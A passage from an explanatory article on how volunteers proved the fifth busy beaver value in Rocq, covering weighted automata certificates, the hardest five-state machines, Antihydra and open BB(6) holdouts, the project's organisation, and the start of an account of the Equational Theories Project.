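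A weighted automaton solves this problem by giving each move a whole-number weight and keeping a running total as it reads. For 0^n1^n, it can add 1 for each 0 and subtract 1 for each 1, using two states to check that no 0 follows a 1. It accepts if the final total is 0, so it accepts 000111, whose total is 3 − 3 = 0, and rejects 0000000111, whose total is 7 − 3 = 4.

Weighted finite automata reduction uses two weighted automata, one for each side of the tape, which both read towards the head. A class of configurations is defined by the states of the two automata, the state of the Turing machine, the symbol under its head, and a range for the automata's combined total. Starting from the blank tape with a total of 0, the checking program adds every class that a step can lead to, unless no tape could produce a total in that class's range.

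Blanchard and colleagues work through a machine for which the proof succeeds only if the weights are used. If we ignore the weights, the classes eventually include a halting configuration. But the only path to it goes through a class whose total must be at least 2, and there the left automaton always contributes 0 and the right one at most 0. No real tape fits that description, so the checking program drops the class, which also removes the halting configuration.

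The method settles 17 machines. Intensive searches found no closed set for these machines that an ordinary finite automaton can recognise. Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that none exists, but they have not proved it. For four states, simpler methods were enough. Loop detection settled 838,066 of the 858,909 machines, n-grams settled 20,841, and word lists settled the last two.

A weighted total can compare the lengths of rows, but it is a limited summary of the tape. Some of the sporadic machines run two counters that must stay synchronized, and proving that these machines never stop required tracking how the counters' digits change.

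### Finding a proof and checking it

For most machines, Rocq finds the proof itself by running the loop and n-gram deciders with a fixed series of settings. The deciders' soundness theorems guarantee that their results are correct. For 8,228 of the remaining machines, Coq-BB5 contains a table that lists which method to use and the settings or other data it needs. The table also saves time, because Rocq runs the 47-million-step simulation only on the 183 machines the table lists as halting.

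This table includes the 6,577 machines assigned to word lists. For each machine, a C++ program outside the proof tried different block lengths and thresholds until it found a combination that worked. The block lengths range from 1 to 38 and the thresholds from 2 to 4. Rocq uses these settings to rebuild the whole graph and check that it is closed, so the proof does not rely on the search program being correct.

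For the automata, even more of the work took place outside Rocq. Coq-BB5 only checks 40 stored certificates, 23 ordinary and 17 weighted, and contains no program that searches for automata. Some of the ordinary automata came from several weeks of almost brute-force searching, and others were translated from proofs by different methods. Most of the weighted automata also came from brute-force searches, but people built the certificates for the helices by hand. The helices are a family of machines named after the double spirals in pictures of their runs. Their certificates have about 50 states for each side of the tape, while the other weighted certificates have fewer than ten. BusyBeaverWiki's *Code repositories* lists some of the search programs, including one in Python that uses a SAT solver, a general tool for solving logical constraints.

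A bug in any of these search programs cannot lead to a false theorem, because the soundness theorem for the checking program covers every machine and every possible certificate. If the checking program accepts a machine's certificate, that machine never halts.

A bug in the search can delay the project or leave a machine unsettled, but it cannot get a halting machine accepted as one that runs forever. For the small machine 1RB---_0RA---, a faulty search might output the set that contains only the blank tape. This set fails the second property because the machine writes a 1 on its first step. If the search instead output the set of all configurations, that set would fail the third property because some of them are halting configurations. A valid certificate attached to the wrong machine would normally fail too, because the check uses the instruction table of the machine it is attached to.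 If it passed, it would be a valid proof for that machine as well. When a check fails, the machine remains a holdout and the proof stays unfinished.

Contributors found a bug in the first version of the backward reasoning decider, which was ordinary code without a formal proof. Splitting the search from the check also reduces the amount of code that needs such a proof. To run a full search for automata inside Rocq, contributors would have had to prove that the whole program, including its optimizations for speed, never reports a wrong result. With certificates, they only had to prove that the much simpler check is correct, and they could write the search in any language and change it freely.

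## Which machines defeated the general methods, and why is BB(6) still open?

Thirteen five-state machines got past every decider and every automatic search for certificates, so each needed a proof of its own. Georgi Georgiev had singled out all of them in 2003. Eight were on his list of 43 unsolved machines, which is where names like Skelet #17 come from, and he had marked the other five as easy to prove by hand. Blanchard and colleagues group them as follows:

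| Group | Machines | Behaviour | What the proof had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finned machines | 5 | Change three numbers on the tape together | A linear relation between the numbers always holds |
| Shift overflow counters | 5 | Run two binary counters, with a complicated reset after an overflow | No second overflow happens during a reset |
| Skelet #10 | 1 | Runs two counters based on Fibonacci numbers | The counters stay in step |
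| Skelet #1 | 1 | Looks chaotic for a very long time | It eventually repeats a pattern |
| Skelet #17 | 1 | Transforms a list of numbers | A certain kind of list keeps returning in a longer form |

Each Finned machine stores three numbers as rows of marks and would halt if they ever stopped satisfying an equation of the same general kind as x + y = 2z. Ordinary finite automata cannot keep such counts, and a contributor known as Iijil argued in 2023 that no finite automaton describes a closed set for Finned #3. Justin Blanchard wrote certificates by hand that resemble those for weighted automata, and Maja Kądziołka translated them into Rocq. Contributors have since reported that an extended version of the repeated word list method also solves these machines, so the label "sporadic" partly reflects which methods were available in 2024.

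A shift overflow counter mostly adds 1 to one of its two counters. When a counter overflows into a new digit, as when 111 becomes 1000, the machine starts a reset, and a second overflow during the reset would make it halt. Shawn Ligocki worked out this behaviour, proved informally that one of the five machines never halts, and stated conjectures about the others. Jason Yuen and Kądziołka then proved all five cases in Rocq, using a property that holds throughout the reset and rules out a second overflow.

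Skelet #10 writes numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). For example, 17 = 13 + 3 + 1 becomes 100101, where each digit shows whether the sum uses the corresponding Fibonacci number. Every whole number has exactly one such sum without two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. The machine keeps one counter at each end of the tape, in slightly different encodings, and halts only if they get out of sync. The difficulty presumably lies in comparing the two counters, since the n-gram method settles five-state machines that have only one Fibonacci counter. Dan Briggs and Ligocki analysed the machine independently, and Kądziołka formalised Ligocki's proof.

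### A loop that starts after 10^51 steps

Skelet #1 is a translated cycler, like most five-state machines, but it runs for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps before its repeating pattern appears, and each repetition takes 8,468,569,863 steps. The loop decider would eventually recognise the pattern, but at a billion steps per second that would take more than 10^35 years.

Pavel Kropitz and Ligocki found the loop with accelerated simulation, which replaces long stretches of a run with a calculation. For example, if a machine in state A reads a 1, and its instruction is to write a 1, move right and stay in state A (1RA), it will cross a row of a million 1s in a million steps and leave them unchanged. A simulator can therefore move the head to the end of the row in one operation. Simple rules like this can be combined into rules that cover much longer stretches.

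Ligocki also analysed the machine in detail and published the result in a March 2023 blog post called *Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think*. The caution was reasonable, because a mistake in one shortcut would have invalidated every later calculation, and nobody could check the answer by running the machine without shortcuts. Kądziołka then proved the result in Rocq. Jeffrey Huang calculated only later how many steps the machine takes before it loops, because the proof did not require that number.

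### A counter hidden in a list

According to Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, members of the project generally agreed that Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 were the two hardest machines. Skelet #17 stores a list of numbers on its tape, writing the number n as n copies of 10 and separating the numbers with single 1s. savask worked out how the list changes, and Xu restated the rules, starting from the list (0, 2, 4, 0):

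- If the last number is −1, delete it.
- If every number is even, halt if the first two are both 0. Otherwise add 1 to the first number, subtract 1 from the last, and put two 0s in front.
- If only the first number is odd, add 1 to it and put a 0 in front.
- In all other cases, find the rightmost odd number, add 1 to the number on its left, and subtract 1 from the last number in the list.

Looking at which numbers are odd reveals a pattern in changes that otherwise seem haphazard. In the table below, the middle column shows each list without its last number, with the remaining numbers replaced by 0 if even and 1 if odd. The last column gives the value of those digits in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbours differ in only one digit (0 to 4 are 000, 001, 011, 010 and 110).

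| List | Even or odd | Value in Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4, 0) | 000 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 2, 4, −1) | 00100 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 1, 2, 4) | 0010 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1, 2, 3) | 0110 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 1, 3, 2) | 0111 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 2, 3, 1) | 0101 | 6 |
| (0, 1, 2, 4, 0) | 0100 | 7 |
| (1, 1, 2, 4, −1) | 1100 | 8 |
| (1, 1, 2, 4) | 110 | 4 |
| (2, 1, 2, 3) | 010 | 3 |
| (2, 1, 3, 2) | 011 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 3, 1) | 001 | 1 |
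| (2, 2, 4, 0) | 000 | 0 |

The list contains a counter that moves up or down by 1, except when the list changes length. Deleting the last number halves the counter's value, rounding down. The whole cycle in the table only adds 2 to the first number in the list. Xu proved that many such cycles follow, each adding 2 to exactly one number, and worked out which number each cycle changes. After enough cycles, (0, 2, 4, 0) becomes (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 0), which then becomes (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 0). Every list of this form leads to a longer one, so the machine never halts.

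Xu sketched this argument in 2023, and mxdys completed a Rocq proof in 2024. Xu describes the Rocq proof as an adaptation of the sketch, while Blanchard and colleagues call it a different proof. The Rocq proof is almost 7,000 lines long and was the last piece of Coq-BB5, where Skelet #17 had at an earlier stage been the only holdout. The July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter on busy beaver research, reports that Marcelo Fornet used an AI model to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean, with Skelet #17 and Skelet #1 again coming last.

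### What people supplied

A decider can settle a machine without anyone understanding what the machine does. For the sporadic machines, people started by finding a simpler description of the behaviour. In *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, Brubaker compares describing a Turing machine step by step to describing a pocket calculator by its transistors. There are no lists or Gray code in Skelet #17's instruction table, and savask had to notice the list before anyone could look for a pattern in it.

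The description then suggested an invariant, such as a linear relation that always holds or a kind of list that always recurs. Simulations could support such a guess but not prove it. Ligocki's conjectures about the shift overflow counters were useful before anyone had proved them, because they gave Yuen and Kądziołka definite statements to work on.

Some six-state machines have a description at least as simple as that of Skelet #17, but nobody has found an invariant for them.

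### Antihydra

Ligocki coined the name Cryptid in October 2023 for a machine whose behaviour follows a fairly simple mathematical rule that leads to an unsolved problem presumed to be hard. The best-known example with six states is Antihydra, 1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, mxdys reported its apparently random behaviour on 28 June 2024, and the contributor Racheline soon found the rules behind it.

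Let A(a, b) stand for a tape with a row of a 1s, then a single 0, then a row of b 1s, with the machine in state E on the blank cell just after them. Then:

- If b = 2k, the machine reaches A(a + 2, 3k + 2).
- If b = 2k + 1 and a is at least 1, it reaches A(a − 1, 3k + 3).
- If b = 2k + 1 and a = 0, it halts.

To get from one of these configurations to the next, the head repeatedly crosses part of the tape. Each pass shortens one row of 1s by two and lengthens another by three, so b grows by about half. An odd b leaves an extra 1 at the end of this process, which is why odd and even values have different effects on a. The machine reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps and continues as follows:

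| Rules applied | a | b | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 169 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 419 |
| 4 | 5 | 36 | 919 |
| 5 | 7 | 56 | 2,128 |
| 6 | 9 | 86 | 4,841 |

Adding 4 to each b gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. Each number after the first is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. Each even number adds 2 to a, and each odd one subtracts 1. Antihydra therefore halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

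It almost certainly never does, if odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails. In that case a goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability, so it rises by half a unit per move on average. Let P(a) be the probability that it ever falls to −1, which stands for halting. Considering the next move gives

P(a) = ½P(a + 2) + ½P(a − 1), with P(−1) = 1.

The solution that approaches 0 as a grows is P(a) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(a+1), or about 0.618^(a+1). This gives a 62% chance of halting at the start, when a = 0, but less than 1% by the last row of the table. Simulations have since applied the rules 2^38 (about 275 billion) times, and a has passed 2^37. The estimated chance of halting from there is below 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

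That number is only as reliable as the comparison with coin tosses. Antihydra's starting number, 8, fixes the whole sequence, so no random choices are involved. The first 275 billion terms look random enough, but nobody has proved that the rest can't contain a long enough run with too many odd numbers. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model of this kind can give a 100% chance of halting for a machine proved never to halt.

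A proof would only have to show that odd numbers never outnumber even ones by more than two to one, not that the sequence behaves like coin tosses, but even this seems out of reach. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. According to BusyBeaverWiki, subtracting 1 from any number in Antihydra's sequence gives K × (3/2)^n rounded down, for some fixed K. A long-standing problem posed by Kurt Mahler is a similar question about the fractional parts of such products.

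The five-state proof succeeded partly because none of its machines was a Cryptid, which Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge was luck. Hydra, a Cryptid with two states and five symbols, uses the same multiplication rule as Antihydra. Its table has ten entries, just like that of a five-state machine with two symbols, and both kinds of machine have 21^10 possible tables. Bigfoot, a Cryptid with three states and three symbols, has only nine entries. No known principle ruled out a similar machine with five states and two symbols, and one would have been enough to leave BB(5) open.

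### How much of BB(6) remains

The six-state tree contains about 33 billion machines, roughly 180 times as many as the five-state one. Deciders settle nearly all of them, and contributors had also written about 2,000 individual proofs by the time Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR* (2025), a yearly review, reports that the number of holdouts fell from 3,571 to 1,326 during 2025. It continued to fall in 2026:

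| Date | Holdouts |
|---|---|
| End of July 2026 | 1,064 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

The latest figure, from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, counts machines with equivalent behaviour as one. Counting them separately gives 1,303. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's drop.

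These counts are a poor guide to how close BB(6) is to being solved, because a Cryptid counts as one holdout, just like a machine that will soon be solved. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) had 17 entries for six-state Cryptids, one of them for a family of 16 related machines. All 17 were still there in November, along with three new ones, so nobody had solved any of the original entries.

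People have solved some Cryptids of another kind, those built deliberately to test a known conjecture. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* gives the example of a machine that James Randels described in 1965, which halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in 1994 showed that the machine never halts.

Halting machines are also harder to handle with six states. The six-state champion, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers (2^2^2 and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A contributor proved in Rocq that it halts, using rules that cover huge numbers of steps at a time. Aaronson recalls in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the record before 2022 was only 10^36,534. Any remaining holdout might run longer than the champion and then halt.

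Some Cryptids probably halt. Ten of the 20 entries on the November list, including a machine called Lucy's Moonlight, are expected to halt eventually, based on probabilistic arguments like the one for Antihydra. Another entry has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of ending in a loop. To establish BB(6), researchers would have to prove whether each of these machines halts and compare the running time of any that do with the record.

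### Could BB(7) or BB(8) be unprovable?

BB(6) might only need better mathematics, but proof must eventually fail for larger numbers of states. The 748-state machine from the start of this account shows that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(748) if ZF is consistent. Every consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check has a similar limit. A stronger system may prove more values, but it has its own limit, and people need a reason to trust its extra axioms.

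A system that cannot prove the value of BB for some number of states cannot prove it for any larger number either. If we could prove the value of BB(9), for example, we could in principle find BB(8) by running every eight-state machine for that many steps and seeing which ones halted.

Nobody knows the limit for ZF, but the known upper bound keeps falling. In August 2025, the smallest known machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory had 432 states. By October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, Vladimir Reshetnikov had one with 215, and Elliot Glazer had produced a machine-checked proof about it. Even these machines are probably much larger than necessary, because people built them to carry out a particular search. The smallest machine known to test a weak form of the Collatz conjecture shrank from 124 states in 2021 to 14 in 2026.

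Antihydra shows that searching through machines can turn up hard problems in far smaller ones than people manage to build on purpose. Seven-state machines have about 5,000 times as many possible tables as six-state ones, and eight-state machines have many more. Whether one of them halts might depend on a statement that ZF, the system most mathematicians accept as their foundation, can neither prove nor disprove. If so, ZF could not prove the value of BB(7) or BB(8). Aaronson has published less extreme conjectures, that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker system for reasoning about whole numbers, cannot prove the value of BB(10).

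None of this shows that any particular small machine is unprovable. Every machine that researchers have proved to be beyond ZF has hundreds of states and was designed for that purpose. Whether Antihydra halts is still an open question, and mathematicians may one day prove that it never does, as they did with the machine for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Even machines that resist every decider vary widely in difficulty. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (August 2026) reports a discussion in which Ligocki suggested treating Cryptids as points on a spectrum, with Fermat's Last Theorem as one of the easier ones. Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 were hard, but Ligocki explained that they do not qualify as Cryptids because their halting conditions have no simple restatement and no link to a known hard problem.

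A six-state machine known as BMO1 is harder to classify. Whether it halts depends on a sequence of pairs that starts with (a, b) = (1, 2). If a is at least b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2), and otherwise it is (2a + 1, b − a). This gives (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18) and so on. The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. Nobody knows whether that happens, and nobody has connected the question to a famous problem, so the wiki lists BMO1 only as a potential Cryptid. BMO9, another machine that mxdys posed as a puzzle on 1 August 2026, was off the list of holdouts by 24 September.

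Determining BB(7) or BB(8) requires solving even the hardest machine in each list, so solving typical holdouts is little evidence that anyone can finish. But predictions about where progress will stop have a poor record. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless", and Brady proved the value 20 years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove BB(5) = 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues proved it, and have jokingly predicted that nobody will ever prove BB(6).

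## How did the volunteers divide the work and decide what to believe?

Before 2022, researchers had published several sweeping claims about four-state and five-state machines that nobody else could easily check. Brady's 1983 proof of BB(4) is the mildest case. His program sorted all but a few of the difficult machines into families that provably run forever, and for the rest he relied on his own reading of printouts. There were 27 of these remaining machines, according to the Wikipedia article *Busy beaver*.

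Georgiev's 2003 program, bbfind, left only 43 five-state machines undecided. He published the code, so anyone could run it, but running it only reproduces the verdicts. To check whether they were right, a reader had to work out what 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal did. On four-state machines, bbfind left none undecided and arrived at 107, in agreement with Brady. That agreement supported both results, but it would not have revealed a fault that appears only with five states.

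In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported a "symbolic induction prover" that left 1,000 five-state machines undecided, and he claimed to have proved by hand that 900 of these never halt. He described the method, but Blanchard and colleagues know of no public copy of the code or the 900 proofs. Even if the proofs were available, one person checking them at an hour each would need more than five months of full-time work.

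Anyone with a computer could check a record-breaking machine by running it. Uwe Schult's machine, which won a two-day contest in Dortmund in the early 1980s, halted after 134,467 steps. But a proof of BB(5) also had to show that 133 million machines never halt, which can't be confirmed just by running them.

### A public list and two rules

Tristan Stérin launched the Busy Beaver Challenge in March 2022 to prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Its website gave everyone the same starting point, the database of 88,664,064 undecided machines described earlier. Anyone could look up a machine and see a picture of its run, which helped people study the machines and also attracted curious visitors. The project also had a forum and a wiki, but most of the discussion took place on its Discord chat server.

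Nobody assigned tasks, and Stérin describes the organisation in his talk slides as "No management". Typically one person or a small group wrote a decider, ran it on the undecided machines and posted the results on Discord for others to use. Contributors shared more than 20 collections of deciders, in languages including C++, Go, Rust, Haskell, Python and PHP. The project didn't require a particular language, so people who preferred proof assistants could later contribute too.

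According to Blanchard and colleagues, most contributors have no academic affiliation. Many work in software or are students, a majority seem to be under 30, and most have never met in person. Some, including mxdys, are anonymous. Blanchard and colleagues believe this helped people feel at ease. It also meant that the volunteers could not rely on a contributor's reputation and needed another reason to believe a result.

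Stérin's answer was two rules, which applied to every decider and to the program that produced the database:

1. Another contributor had to write an independent version and get matching results.
2. Someone had to write a proof, in ordinary mathematical language, that the algorithm's verdicts are always correct.

The loop decider from earlier shows why the project needed both. If a programmer compares the head's positions one step too early, a second programmer who starts from the description is unlikely to make the same mistake, so the two lists of solved machines will probably differ. But if the description omits the head's positions, both programs will treat a machine that is only crossing a long row of 1s as if it were looping forever, and their results will match. A written proof should expose this mistake, because its author has to explain why the repetition must continue, but only if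 the author or a reader notices that the explanation fails.

A few people kept track of what the group had established. Blanchard and colleagues call them research maintainers and compare their work to running an open-source software project. The official announcement, bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024), lists five: Justin Blanchard, Pavel Kropitz, Shawn Ligocki, Maja Kądziołka and Stérin. All five also contributed research or software.

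### An unplanned formal proof

When the project began, Stérin dreamt of someday having some formal proofs and guessed that it would take five years, but the first came within months. In 2022 Nathan Fenner started verifying deciders in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic checker for proofs about programs. Kądziołka began writing deciders in Rocq in 2023, aiming to translate them into OCaml so they would run faster. Her collection, busycoq, grew to include proofs, some written with Jason Yuen, for 12 of the 13 sporadic machines.

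In spring 2024 mxdys released Coq-BB5, which surprised most of the community. Blanchard and colleagues list four stages: a version with 82 holdouts, a version with one holdout (Skelet #17), the complete proof, and a faster version of that proof. According to the project's register of contributions, the version with one holdout dates from April, and mxdys added the missing proof in May. The public announcement came on 2 July, after outside Rocq experts confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

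The main part of Coq-BB5 has 27,274 lines and 638 lemmas. Another 10,553 lines and 319 lemmas include the proofs taken from busycoq. The methods behind it date from the 1960s to 2024:

| Part of Coq-BB5 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Enumeration of the machines | Brady's method from the 1960s, newly programmed and proved in Rocq by mxdys |
| Loop detection | New method by mxdys |
| n-gram method | Fenner's 2023 simplification of Georgiev's technique, with cell histories added by mxdys |
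| Repeated word lists | New method by mxdys |
| Automata and weighted automata | Methods by Blanchard, Mateusz Naściszewski, Konrad Deka and Iijil, with stored certificates |
| 12 sporadic machines | Rocq proofs from busycoq |
| Skelet #17 | New Rocq proof by mxdys, after work by savask and Chris Xu |

The proof drew on two years of shared work, but mxdys added new methods as well as translating existing arguments into Coq. Cell histories and repeated word lists alone settled 893,852 machines. Contributors had already written other programs for some of these machines, such as a decider for bouncers, which Coq-BB5 doesn't use. Blanchard and colleagues judge that without the new methods, even an informal proof of BB(5) would have been far more complicated.

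The proof made the database obsolete, because Rocq now generates the machines itself. It also made the two rules unnecessary for everything the theorem covers. If Rocq has accepted a proof that a decider is always correct, a second version of the decider adds very little.

The project still used the older practice of comparing independent calculations for results outside the theorem. Radó also asked for the largest number of 1s that a halting machine can leave on its tape. For five states the answer is 4,098, which the project calculated by running ordinary programs on the list of machines that Coq-BB5 had verified. Rocq did not check those programs, so the project asked for three independent calculations, and all three agreed.

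### Why strangers could share the work

The volunteers could study each Turing machine separately. A contributor could spend months on Skelet #10 without waiting for anyone else, and a failed attempt didn't affect other people's results. In most long proofs, later steps rely on earlier ones, so people have to agree on a plan and on exact intermediate statements before they can divide the work.

The tree of machines has this kind of dependence, since a holdout may have further machines below it. Contributors working from the database mostly avoided this difficulty. If the conjecture was correct, none of the machines in the database would ever halt, so they had no machines below them and people could tackle them in any order.

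This freedom led to some duplicated work, which was sometimes useful. Dan Briggs had begun analysing some of Georgiev's 43 machines by hand in 2010, before the project existed. He and Ligocki later analysed Skelet #10 independently, which gave other members more reason to trust their results before Kądziołka's formal proof.

The database also provided a public count of the remaining machines, which Blanchard and colleagues credit with encouraging people to join. Someone who wrote a new decider could see how much it reduced the count, even if they understood little of the rest of the project. The count was less useful for judging how much work was left, since each machine counted as one whether it needed ten seconds of computing or a year of thought.

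Easy checking mattered most for trust, and the project achieved it only gradually. Under the original rules, when one person wrote a decider, others had to program it again and read a mathematical proof. Certificates reduce this work because one verified checker can handle certificates from anyone. With a complete Rocq proof, checking each additional argument takes mainly computer time. A reader can now accept the result on Skelet #17 without following Xu's paper or knowing who mxdys is.

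Starting without Rocq probably helped as well. If Stérin had required it from the first day, as the Equational Theories Project later required Lean, many contributors who wrote quick programs in C++ or Python might never have taken part. Their experiments showed which methods worked before anyone spent months proving them correct. But Kądziołka and mxdys then had to rewrite much of this work in Rocq.

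### The costs of working this way

Many newcomers said they felt overwhelmed. By the time Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper, about 400 people had exchanged some 135,000 messages on Discord, and the results were scattered among them. The Polymath Project, an earlier experiment in solving mathematical problems together online, held its discussions mainly in blog comments. Chat lets people respond within seconds, but it is much harder to read afterwards than blog comments are.

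In July 2025 members started a monthly newsletter because so much was happening that it was hard to keep up, according to its first issue on BusyBeaverWiki. The project also has a register that lists 75 contributions, including the complete proof by mxdys, and shows which earlier contributions each one depends on.

But much of the underlying evidence is still on Discord. In August 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, members discussed how to preserve the messages that the wiki cites as sources, which could be deleted. They had previously rejected a public archive of the whole server because it would have changed how they talked. Stérin keeps a private copy, and in September another member began a public archive for people who choose to be included. The BB(5) theorem doesn't depend on these messages, since its proof is public and complete, but for informal arguments about other machines, a deleted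 conversation may be the only explanation of why people believe a result.

The project also depends heavily on a few people. The Discord server has about 1,300 members, of whom around 100 are active in a given month. Stérin counts 19 people whose contributions reached the final proof, and two of them, Kądziołka and mxdys, did most of the formalization.

Progress since then has relied even more on mxdys. The newsletter records eight new lists of six-state holdouts from July to September 2026, and mxdys released all of them. BusyBeaverWiki reports that when a member claimed on 4 September to have proved that a six-state machine never halts, mxdys confirmed it in Rocq the next day, but that members' informal solutions for three machines with three states and three symbols waited more than 200 days before mxdys formalised them in March 2026.

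Because of such delays, the community now keeps two counts of unsolved machines. For machines with three states and three symbols, bbchallenge's table of holdouts lists four by the informal standard and six by the formal one. Readers can choose how much evidence to require, which they could not do with Georgiev's or Hertel's totals.

Because Coq-BB5 is a formal proof, nobody has to take mxdys's word for anything in it. If mxdys left, the proof would remain just as convincing, but extending it to new machines would become much slower, at least until someone else learned to do the same work.

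### A gap that matching results can hide

The community still studies many problems without formal proofs, and one of them shows how an enumeration can go wrong. It involves CounterScript, a tiny programming language that a contributor called Azerty created in 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *CounterScript* lists the language's three instructions, which act on counters that start at 0: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 if the counter is above 0, and repeat a block of instructions while a counter is above 0. BBCS(n) is the largest counter value that any halting program with n instructions can produce.

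For 11 instructions the value is 20. The best program adds 1 to counter A five times, then repeats a loop until A is 0. Each pass subtracts 1 from A once and adds 1 to counter B four times, so B ends at 20. As with BB(5), proving that no program does better means listing all the programs and showing that the others either halt with at most 20 or never halt.

On 29 June 2026, Azerty found several bugs in the program that generates the list. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a new run left 51 holdouts. Azerty found more bugs the next day, and the run after that also left 51. The unchanged total was not a reliable sign that the list was sound. On 16 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki, Azerty found a logical leap in a claimed equivalence, and the list had to be generated again.

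An equivalence of this sort presumably allows the enumeration to skip programs that duplicate others, but it is easy to get one wrong. For example, adding 1 to a counter and then subtracting 1 has no overall effect, so an enumeration can safely skip longer programs that contain this pair of instructions. However, subtracting 1 and then adding 1 changes a counter that is at 0, because the subtraction does nothing and the counter ends at 1. An enumeration that skips both pairs will miss programs that behave differently from everything on its list.

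Reproducing the enumeration would not reveal this mistake if the second programmer used the same rule, because both lists would lack the same programs. Requiring a written proof offers more protection, but a person can overlook the case where the counter is 0. In Rocq, no one could complete the proof without dealing with that case. The pruning rules behind Stérin's database carried the same kind of risk until Coq-BB5 made it obsolete.

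CounterScript was only a few months old and much less closely studied than BB(5), so the episode is not a fair test of how well the two rules worked in practice. The damage was also small, since the new enumeration left the same single holdout and the value of 20 did not change. Three people, known as sheep, racheline and Tobias B, had already proved separately that the holdout never halts. Their agreement was good evidence about that program, but it could not have revealed that another program was missing from the list.

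## How did the Equational Theories Project settle 22 million implications?

The Equational Theories Project worked out which simple laws of algebra follow from which others. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024, less than three months after the announcement of BB(5), as an experiment in collaborating on mathematics with machine assistance. Unlike the Busy Beaver Challenge, it centred on formal proofs from the start, written in the proof assistant Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025.

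The laws concern magmas, which are sets with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The integers with subtraction are an example. A law is an equation that must hold whichever elements replace its letters, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second.

The project covered every law that uses ◇ at most four times. There are 4,694 of them, if laws that differ only in the names of their letters or the order of their two sides count as the same. Asking whether each law implies each of the 4,693 others gives 22,028,942 questions.

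### One implication and one refutation

The commutative law implies law 4531, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x. Since y ◇ z is an element of the magma, we can prove this in a single rewrite by using the commutative law to swap it with x.

The commutative law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. To show this, we need one magma that obeys the first and breaks the second. Two elements are enough, with an operation that programmers call NAND:

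| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0. The table therefore refutes the implication from commutativity to associativity, along with every other implication from a law it satisfies to a law it does not.

As with halting, no algorithm can answer all questions of this kind, and one of the two answers is easier to confirm. Garrett Birkhoff showed that every true implication has a proof consisting of finitely many rewrites, so a long enough search will find it. A false implication always has a counterexample, but sometimes only an infinite one, which no search through finite tables can find.

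### Getting millions of answers from fewer proofs

Implication is transitive, so if law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C. It follows that if A implies B but not C, then B does not imply C. Duality gives further results, because reversing the order of every product in both laws does not change whether one implies the other. For example, x = x ◇ y does not imply x = y ◇ x, so x = y ◇ x does not imply x = x ◇ y.

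Bolan and colleagues give these totals, which also count each law's implication of itself:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of laws | 8,178,279 | 13,855,357 |
| Pairs settled directly in Lean | 10,657 | 586,925 |

About 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications come from 1,496 laws that only a one-element magma can obey. In the law x = y ◇ z, for instance, the right side does not depend on x, so every element must equal the same product. A one-element magma obeys every law, so each of these laws implies every other law. Some are hard to recognise, such as x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), for which every known proof was found with the help of computers.

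Simple rewriting programs found about 15,000 implications directly, and about four million more followed from these by transitivity. For the rest, contributors mainly used automated theorem provers, such as Vampire and Prover9, which search for proofs without human guidance. To prove that one law implies another, Vampire starts from the first law and the negation of the second, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

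One of the project's proofs starts from law 999, x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)). Under this law, every element is a product, so z ◇ w can be any element. Replacing z ◇ w with the single variable z gives law 86, x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)).

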